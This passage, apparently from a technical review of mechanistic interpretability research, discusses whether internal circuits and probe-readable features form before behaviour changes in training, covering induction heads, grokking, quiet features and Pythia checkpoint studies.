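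The model learned the memorized answers first. Wherever memory gives the right answer, the loss is already close to zero, so there is almost no gradient to build an induction head. If $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of common tokens whose partner in the context differs from the usual one, the remaining fraction of the gradient is approximately

$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v.$$

If both shares are 10 percent, only 19 percent of the gradient remains. The result assumes a large vocabulary and a model that has already learned the memorized answers well.

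Musat and colleagues also trained only four numbers, the three that make up an induction head and one for memory, and got curves close to those of the full model.

Induction circuits can compete. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head and the induction head can occupy layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of two of the matching connections and recorded which circuit became dominant.

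The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching connection started strong. The other circuits were harder to predict. A strong initial connection between layers 1 and 2 also helped the circuit in layers 1 and 3. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need both its own connection and the competing circuit's connection between layers 2 and 3 to start strong.

Musat and colleagues suggest that the two circuits that use layer 1 cooperate because they share a previous-token head. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both because it needs layer 2 for a different function. When the circuit in layers 2 and 3 starts strong, it may suppress the one in layers 1 and 3, so that the one in layers 1 and 2 prevails. The training curves seem to fit this account, but it remains tentative.

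For studies of lead time, this means that an early sign of matching may belong to a circuit that never becomes dominant.

### Whether partial circuits produce partial behavior

As in the theoretical models, copying changes behavior before the rest of the circuit has formed. In the Omniglot task, copying without matching narrows five labels to two, and in the Markov chain task it gives the single-token counts.

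Previous-token attention and matching each have much less effect alone than together, so accuracy can stay near 50 percent while some of the circuit's connections are already changing.

Once matching starts to work, accuracy can rise before the attention pattern looks strong. In the Omniglot model with copying supplied, the output probabilities equal the head's relative attention to the two labels. If the head always gave 51 percent to the correct label and 49 percent to the wrong one, the model would be right every time, but the difference in attention would be only 0.02 and the loss would still be 0.67 nats, barely below the plateau. The behavior would therefore seem to come before the induction head if measured by accuracy, but to develop together with it if measured by loss.

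Additional heads can also hide the stages. When Minegishi and colleagues used two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly. One head continued to rely on memory while the other developed the circuit that uses the full context. Around step 30,000, the second head showed the middle phase's attention pattern. Its circuit was still changing abruptly, but the first head's contribution kept the change from appearing as a jump in the model's accuracy.

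## Cases in which internal structure comes well before behavior

Induction heads look unusual mainly in comparison with a few other abilities, for which researchers have found internal changes during long stretches of training when performance barely changed. These internal changes range widely, from a working circuit to information that researchers can detect only with a probe.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network learns its training examples quickly but takes far longer to get new ones right. The usual task is modular addition, in which the network must add two numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by a fixed number. If the fixed number is 97, then 60 and 50 give 13.

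In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does this once it has grokked. Remainders wrap around like hours on a clock, so the model can treat each number as an angle and add the angles:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b.$$

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" identified the circuit in the finished model, then measured how much of it was present at each point in training. The circuit formed gradually while accuracy on new examples was still flat. Accuracy jumped later, as the model removed what it had memorized. This is still the best example of structure forming long before behavior changes, because the internal measure tracks the same circuit that eventually produces the correct answers.

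In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) tested whether the delay depends on this structure. He trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 9,409 possible sums. Ordinary runs took a median of 19,950 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 95 percent accuracy on the remaining sums. In other runs, he added a second loss that pulled the model's internal vectors together for examples in the same group and pushed them apart for examples in different groups. He grouped the examples by sum, by difference, or at random with the same group sizes.

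| Added grouping | Runs that generalized | Median time relative to an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same sum, weak | 8 of 10 | 1.17 |
| Same sum, medium | 6 of 10 | 1.22 |
| Same sum, strong | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Random | 0 of 20 | Over 2.2 |

With the random grouping, the model did not generalize within 50,000 epochs. It still did when the grouping was by difference, probably because subtraction needs the same angles as addition. This is good evidence that the internal structure affects whether the model generalizes.

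The evidence that it sets the length of the delay is weaker. Grouping by sum made one run 2.75 times as fast, but the median run was faster only when the added loss was at its highest strength. That loss also made the weights two to three times as large, which slows grokking. When Howe held the weights at a smaller size, all ten runs generalized, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed, but the smaller weights could account for much of this. Howe cites a rule in which the delay grows as $e^{7.5\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the size of the weights relative to a critical value, so lowering $\rho$ by 0.1 would roughly halve the delay.

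Howe also reports that structure came before generalization in all 95 runs. In 44 of them the model never generalized, so only the other 51 test the claim. In those, at least one of two measures had passed a fairly low threshold before accuracy reached 95 percent. One measure was the share of variation in the number embeddings that lies in their eight strongest frequencies, and its threshold was 0.45. However, one slow run ended with a share of 0.54 and 28 percent accuracy on new examples, so some of the behavior had already appeared while the structure was incomplete. Howe says accuracy jumps as the internal measures finish rising.

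### Quiet features

Grokking requires a model to see the same examples many times. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in models that saw each example at most once. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and breadth-first search. In six of the tasks, the best achievable loss barely improved at first as they increased compute, then fell quickly. Individual training runs showed the same pattern.

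The researchers trained probes at each position and layer to read intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute, such as the carry in addition. They call a result a "quiet feature" if the probes could read it before the loss fell. They used probes on untrained models as a baseline. Their plots show how far quiet features precede the drop in loss, but they don't give this gap as a number of steps.

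Their causal test removes a feature by changing the residual stream as little as possible until the probe can't tell whether the feature is 0 or 1. If the probe computes $w^\top x+b$ from the vector $x$, the replacement is

$$x^*=x-\frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

In the version published in 2026, Naidu and colleagues compare the resulting accuracy with what happens when they remove a random direction.

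| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 / 32 / 64 bits | Carry | −41.2 / −50.4 / −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 / 32 / 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 / −92.7 / −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Breadth-first search | Points waiting to be visited | −43.6 |
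| Largest-sum stretch of a list | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |

Most of these features clearly matter to the models tested, but those models had already learned the tasks. The loss on 16-bit addition was below a billionth before any feature was removed. The test therefore shows that a trained model uses the feature, not that the feature did anything during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to read after the loss fell, which suggests the model had begun to represent them differently.

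Reading a carry is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a linear probe can compute the carry itself. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the bits of the two numbers, starting from the smallest, the carry out of position $i$ is 1 exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i}2^{j-1}(x_j+y_j)\ \ge\ 2^i.$$

A carry depends on whether a weighted sum of the input bits reaches a threshold, and a linear probe can compute that itself. A model that has only learned to bring the right input bits to the right position could therefore pass the probe test without computing a carry. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one doesn't fully rule this out, because training can make the inputs easier for the probe to read before the model combines them.

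The average loss may also hide early behavior. Adding two 16-bit numbers gives a 17-bit answer, so a model that had mastered only the first bit, which needs no carry, would have reduced its total loss by about 6 percent. Naidu and colleagues found that when models learned addition, features for early positions generally formed first. A fair measure of how far structure precedes behavior would compare each feature with the loss on the bits that need it.

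Even so, a model could plausibly have the carry without its answers changing much. Each bit of the sum depends on two input bits and the carry, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. A model that has the carry but lacks one of the input bits would still get the sum bit right only half the time. Naidu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the loss can't fall much until all the necessary parts are ready.

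### Attention that changes during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied where a model attends, an internal measure closer to those in the induction literature. They trained mostly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the models often found a partial solution, and their outputs tended to be repetitive. Their internal vectors for different tokens became nearly parallel, which made the tokens hard to tell apart. Meanwhile, attention was moving toward the pattern the task required before the loss fell.

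Gopalani and Hu intervened directly on attention during training, which substantially changed both the length of the plateau and the amount of repetition. This is a better causal test than removing a feature from a finished model, because it changes when the model leaves the plateau. It resembles the clamping experiments on induction circuits, in which supplying part of the circuit shortened the plateau.

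In this case, attention patterns developed visibly during the plateau, but in Reddy's network and in Minegishi and colleagues' models, the important ones appeared at about the same time as the jump in accuracy. We therefore can't tell from a long plateau alone whether attention patterns will give an early sign of the jump.

Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the nearly parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. That makes it plausible that these models go through something similar, but it isn't evidence that the attention of future induction heads was changing at that time.

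### Different measures in the same models

How far internal structure precedes behavior can also depend heavily on which internal measure is used. In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) trained models with 405,000 to 85 million parameters on eight tasks at once, from copying a list to multiplication, and compared several internal measures with accuracy on each task over training.

One measure, similar to Xu's participation ratio, is the effective number of directions that the final layer's vectors occupy. It fell sharply in the first 200 steps and then partly recovered. Billa found that in the smallest model it changed before accuracy in 86 percent of cases, with a median lead of about 700 steps. The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to divide training into stages, changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other.

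Both results are less clear than they seem. The number of directions falls at nearly the same time for every task. In an appendix, Billa counts this fall as coming first whenever it reaches its lowest point before the model learns the task. By that rule, nearly any ability learned after the first few hundred steps will seem to have an early internal sign. The smallest model took 44,500 steps to start getting two-digit by one-digit multiplication right, and a change common to every task in the first 200 steps does little to explain why.

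Billa also describes the local learning coefficient inconsistently. In one plot it rises with accuracy on modular arithmetic, but according to the appendix it peaks early and then declines without any distinct transition.

How often the internal change comes first also depends on how behavior is measured. Billa calculated this frequency for hard tasks using several definitions of when the model had learned the task. Most were based on how far the log-probability of the correct answer had risen toward its final value.

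| When the task counts as learned | Typical accuracy then | Internal change first, smallest model | Internal change first, 85-million-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the rise | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% of the rise | 0–15% | 100% | 22% |
| 75% of the rise | 30–65% | 100% | 78% |
| 90% of the rise | 50–90% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% accuracy | 50% | 100% | 89% |

The internal change never came first under the most sensitive definition. Billa reasonably objects that a model with almost no correct answers hasn't acquired the ability. But the model's outputs have already started to improve by then, so the internal change didn't precede every change in behavior.

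Billa also trained probes that could decode answers to hard tasks before the models learned to give them. However, Billa scored the probes on each token and the models on the whole answer. A model with an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of four tokens right would get only 41 percent of answers right. The difference in scoring could therefore account for part of the probes' lead.

To test for causation, Billa froze one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 training steps. With one random seed, freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer sped it up by 8,000. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed it. He concludes that the experiment doesn't provide reliable causal evidence.

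Billa doesn't track induction heads. Of the eight tasks, copying a list is the closest comparison. All the models learned it within a few hundred steps, and in the larger ones internal structure didn't clearly change before behavior. The task doesn't require induction, because a model can copy a list by position alone, without matching tokens. Billa also tested in-context learning in Pythia with 16 prompts that assign new labels to examples. Across his Pythia tests, the number of directions changed after behavior in the 160-million-parameter model, and results were mixed in the 410-million-parameter one.

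### What probes read before training

A probe can succeed before the model has learned anything, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026) runs its probes on untrained Pythia models as well as trained ones. On three sets of questions about numbers, the probes of untrained models scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on yes-or-no distinctions, where guessing would score about 0.5.

The data for fitting and testing the probe contained different number pairs, but the individual numbers overlapped. The paper suggests that the probe could therefore have learned a value for each number from its token and compared the values itself. If so, high scores on these questions do not show that the model has represented which number is larger.

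Other checks rule out some simple explanations for the results on the language questions. With shuffled labels, the probes did little better than guessing, so they were not just flexible enough to fit any labels. In two sets of sentences, probes identified the right verb almost perfectly at the end of training, but the model's output favored that verb more strongly in one set. Both sets used the same verb pairs, so the choice of verbs can't explain the difference.

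Untrained baselines are especially important for induction because untrained heads already mix some information from earlier tokens into each position. A probe might therefore detect the previous token, or that a name has occurred twice, before any head has learned to detect either. The relevant measure is how much better the probe performs on the trained model than on the untrained one.

### Information that is readable but has no measurable effect

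In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared the information probes could read from a model with what the model's output showed and with the effect of changing that information. The study covered six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to the end of training. Xun scored both the probes and the output by their chance of ranking a random correct case above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

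| | Step 1,000 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, every model size | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 | At least 0.99 |
| Output, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.534 | 0.687 | 0.857 | 0.968 |
| Output, 12 billion parameters | 0.524 | 0.662 | 0.815 | 0.909 |

The information seems to precede the behavior by more than 100,000 steps, but we can't tell when it first became readable. The probe's score was already near its maximum at the first checkpoint, and Xun reports no untrained baseline, so the information could have been readable from the start. Most Pythia models also have strong induction heads by step 1,000, so these results can't show whether the information was readable before the heads formed.

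To test for a causal effect, Xun added the probe's direction to the models' vectors and measured the change in their preference for the right answer. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was no larger than that of random directions. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, the probe's direction pushed the model away from the right answer. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, it pushed the model toward the right answer, but that effect was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would produce about two results this extreme among 48.

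The paper's results hardly show representations becoming causal, although according to its subtitle they become readable before they become causal. One possible reason is that the model uses the information along a different direction from the one that best separates the cases for a probe. The test could also easily have missed a small effect in the two largest models, where random directions typically changed the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest effect of a probe direction anywhere in the study was 0.016.

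Xun also found that in one public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, checkpoints labeled as different steps contained identical weights. A report he cites places the duplicates between steps 0 and 6,300. A researcher using those files could conclude that a change early in training happened thousands of steps later than it did. Xun used a different copy after checking that its weights differed between checkpoints.

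### Whether a competing solution hides the ability

Memorization helps explain why internal structure develops long before behavior changes in grokking. The model already answers the training examples correctly, and its memorized solution can interfere with the partly formed circuit on new examples. The circuit can then strengthen for a long time before it determines the model's answers.

Competition has a different effect when it prevents a circuit from forming. In Musat, Pimentel and colleagues' experiment with memorized token pairs, correct answers from memory left little gradient to build an induction head. Competition of this kind delays both the circuit and the behavior, so the circuit does not necessarily form well before the behavior appears.

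Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, describe an intermediate case. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should prefer "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models prefer "John" for a time, so their accuracy falls below 50 percent even as their general loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin identified attention heads that promote the repeated name. By replacing each head's output at the last token with its average on prompts without a repeated name, they found that these heads are one cause of the error.

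In the 160-million-parameter model, an important part of the mature circuit was not yet working during this period. The head that later lowers the repeated name's logit gave less than 1 percent of its attention to the repeated mention and contributed almost nothing to lowering that logit. This is evidence against the idea that copying hides an ability the model already has. The early heads were not doing simple induction at the last token either, because the earlier "to" was followed by "the", not by a name.

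One of Xu's control experiments suggests that competition can also hide copying in a finished model. This affects the in-context learning score less than top-choice accuracy, because the score can reflect a small rise in the right token's probability even when another token is still more likely.

An early internal signal can appear even without competition from memorization. Naidu and colleagues' models saw no example twice and at first performed poorly on both training and test data, yet probe performance still improved before the loss fell.

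### Whether the early parts are useful for something else

As in the three-factor model, one part of a circuit can form long before the rest if that part already improves other predictions. Previous-token heads in language models fit this explanation.

This explanation also fits some of the quiet features. In breadth-first search, representing which points are connected should help a model predict the next one even if it can't yet keep track of the whole search, and the loss on this task did fall gradually before its steep drop. In binary addition, a model that uses the two input bits but not the carry would still get the second bit of the answer right 75 percent of the time, because the first position produces a carry only a quarter of the time. Gathering the input bits early would therefore lower the loss, and it would also help a probe predict the carry.

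Howe's grouping by difference comes closest to a direct experiment. It rewarded features that modular addition also needs, but for a different purpose. Nearly all the runs generalized, but the median run took longer than an ordinary one. Useful features were apparently not enough to speed up the rest of the circuit, although the added loss also made the weights larger, which may have offset any benefit.

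For induction heads, this explanation predicts that generic copying forms very early, previous-token attention forms somewhat early in language models, and the matching that only induction needs forms close to when the behavior appears. Hoogland and colleagues saw roughly this order for the last two. It doesn't account for why the structure's lead over the behavior was so short, since we don't know how much the previous-token heads improved other predictions.

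### Whether the comparison uses different standards

Much of the apparent contrast comes from comparing a probe with a finished circuit. The 2022 study dated induction heads by a test that a head normally passes only when the circuit is nearly complete. Naidu and colleagues dated a single intermediate result, and Xun dated information that may not have affected the output.

If partial structure counts, induction heads also have early signals, such as Xu's participation ratio and the K-composition scores in Hoogland and colleagues' model. Some of the long leads shrink under a stricter standard. None of Howe's runs had more than 80 percent of the embeddings' variation in the eight strongest frequencies without also generalizing, so the long lead in those runs appears when partial structure counts.

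Billa compared different internal measures with the same behavior in the same models. On hard tasks, the number of directions usually changed before accuracy did, while the local learning coefficient never changed first. Both measures have problems, but the results still show that we can't compare two abilities fairly using a different kind of internal measure for each.

The contrast between gradual and abrupt development can't come only from comparing a probe with a circuit, because it also appears between two studies that both tested components the finished model uses. Nanda and colleagues measured parts of the circuit in grokking and found that they strengthened gradually through the plateau. When Singh and colleagues tested an induction head's copying with perfect attention supplied, the ability to copy appeared abruptly.

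A fairer comparison would track the same kinds of evidence for induction and modular addition. For induction, researchers could train probes for the previous token and compare them with an untrained baseline, measure matching and copying separately in the weights, and test the model on repeated random tokens at every checkpoint. For modular addition, they could in the same way probe for the angles that represent the two numbers, measure the step that combines them, and test accuracy on new sums. They would also need to report how long structure precedes behavior as a fraction of the training time before the behavior appears, because an epoch on a few thousand sums isn't comparable to a step on two million tokens of text.
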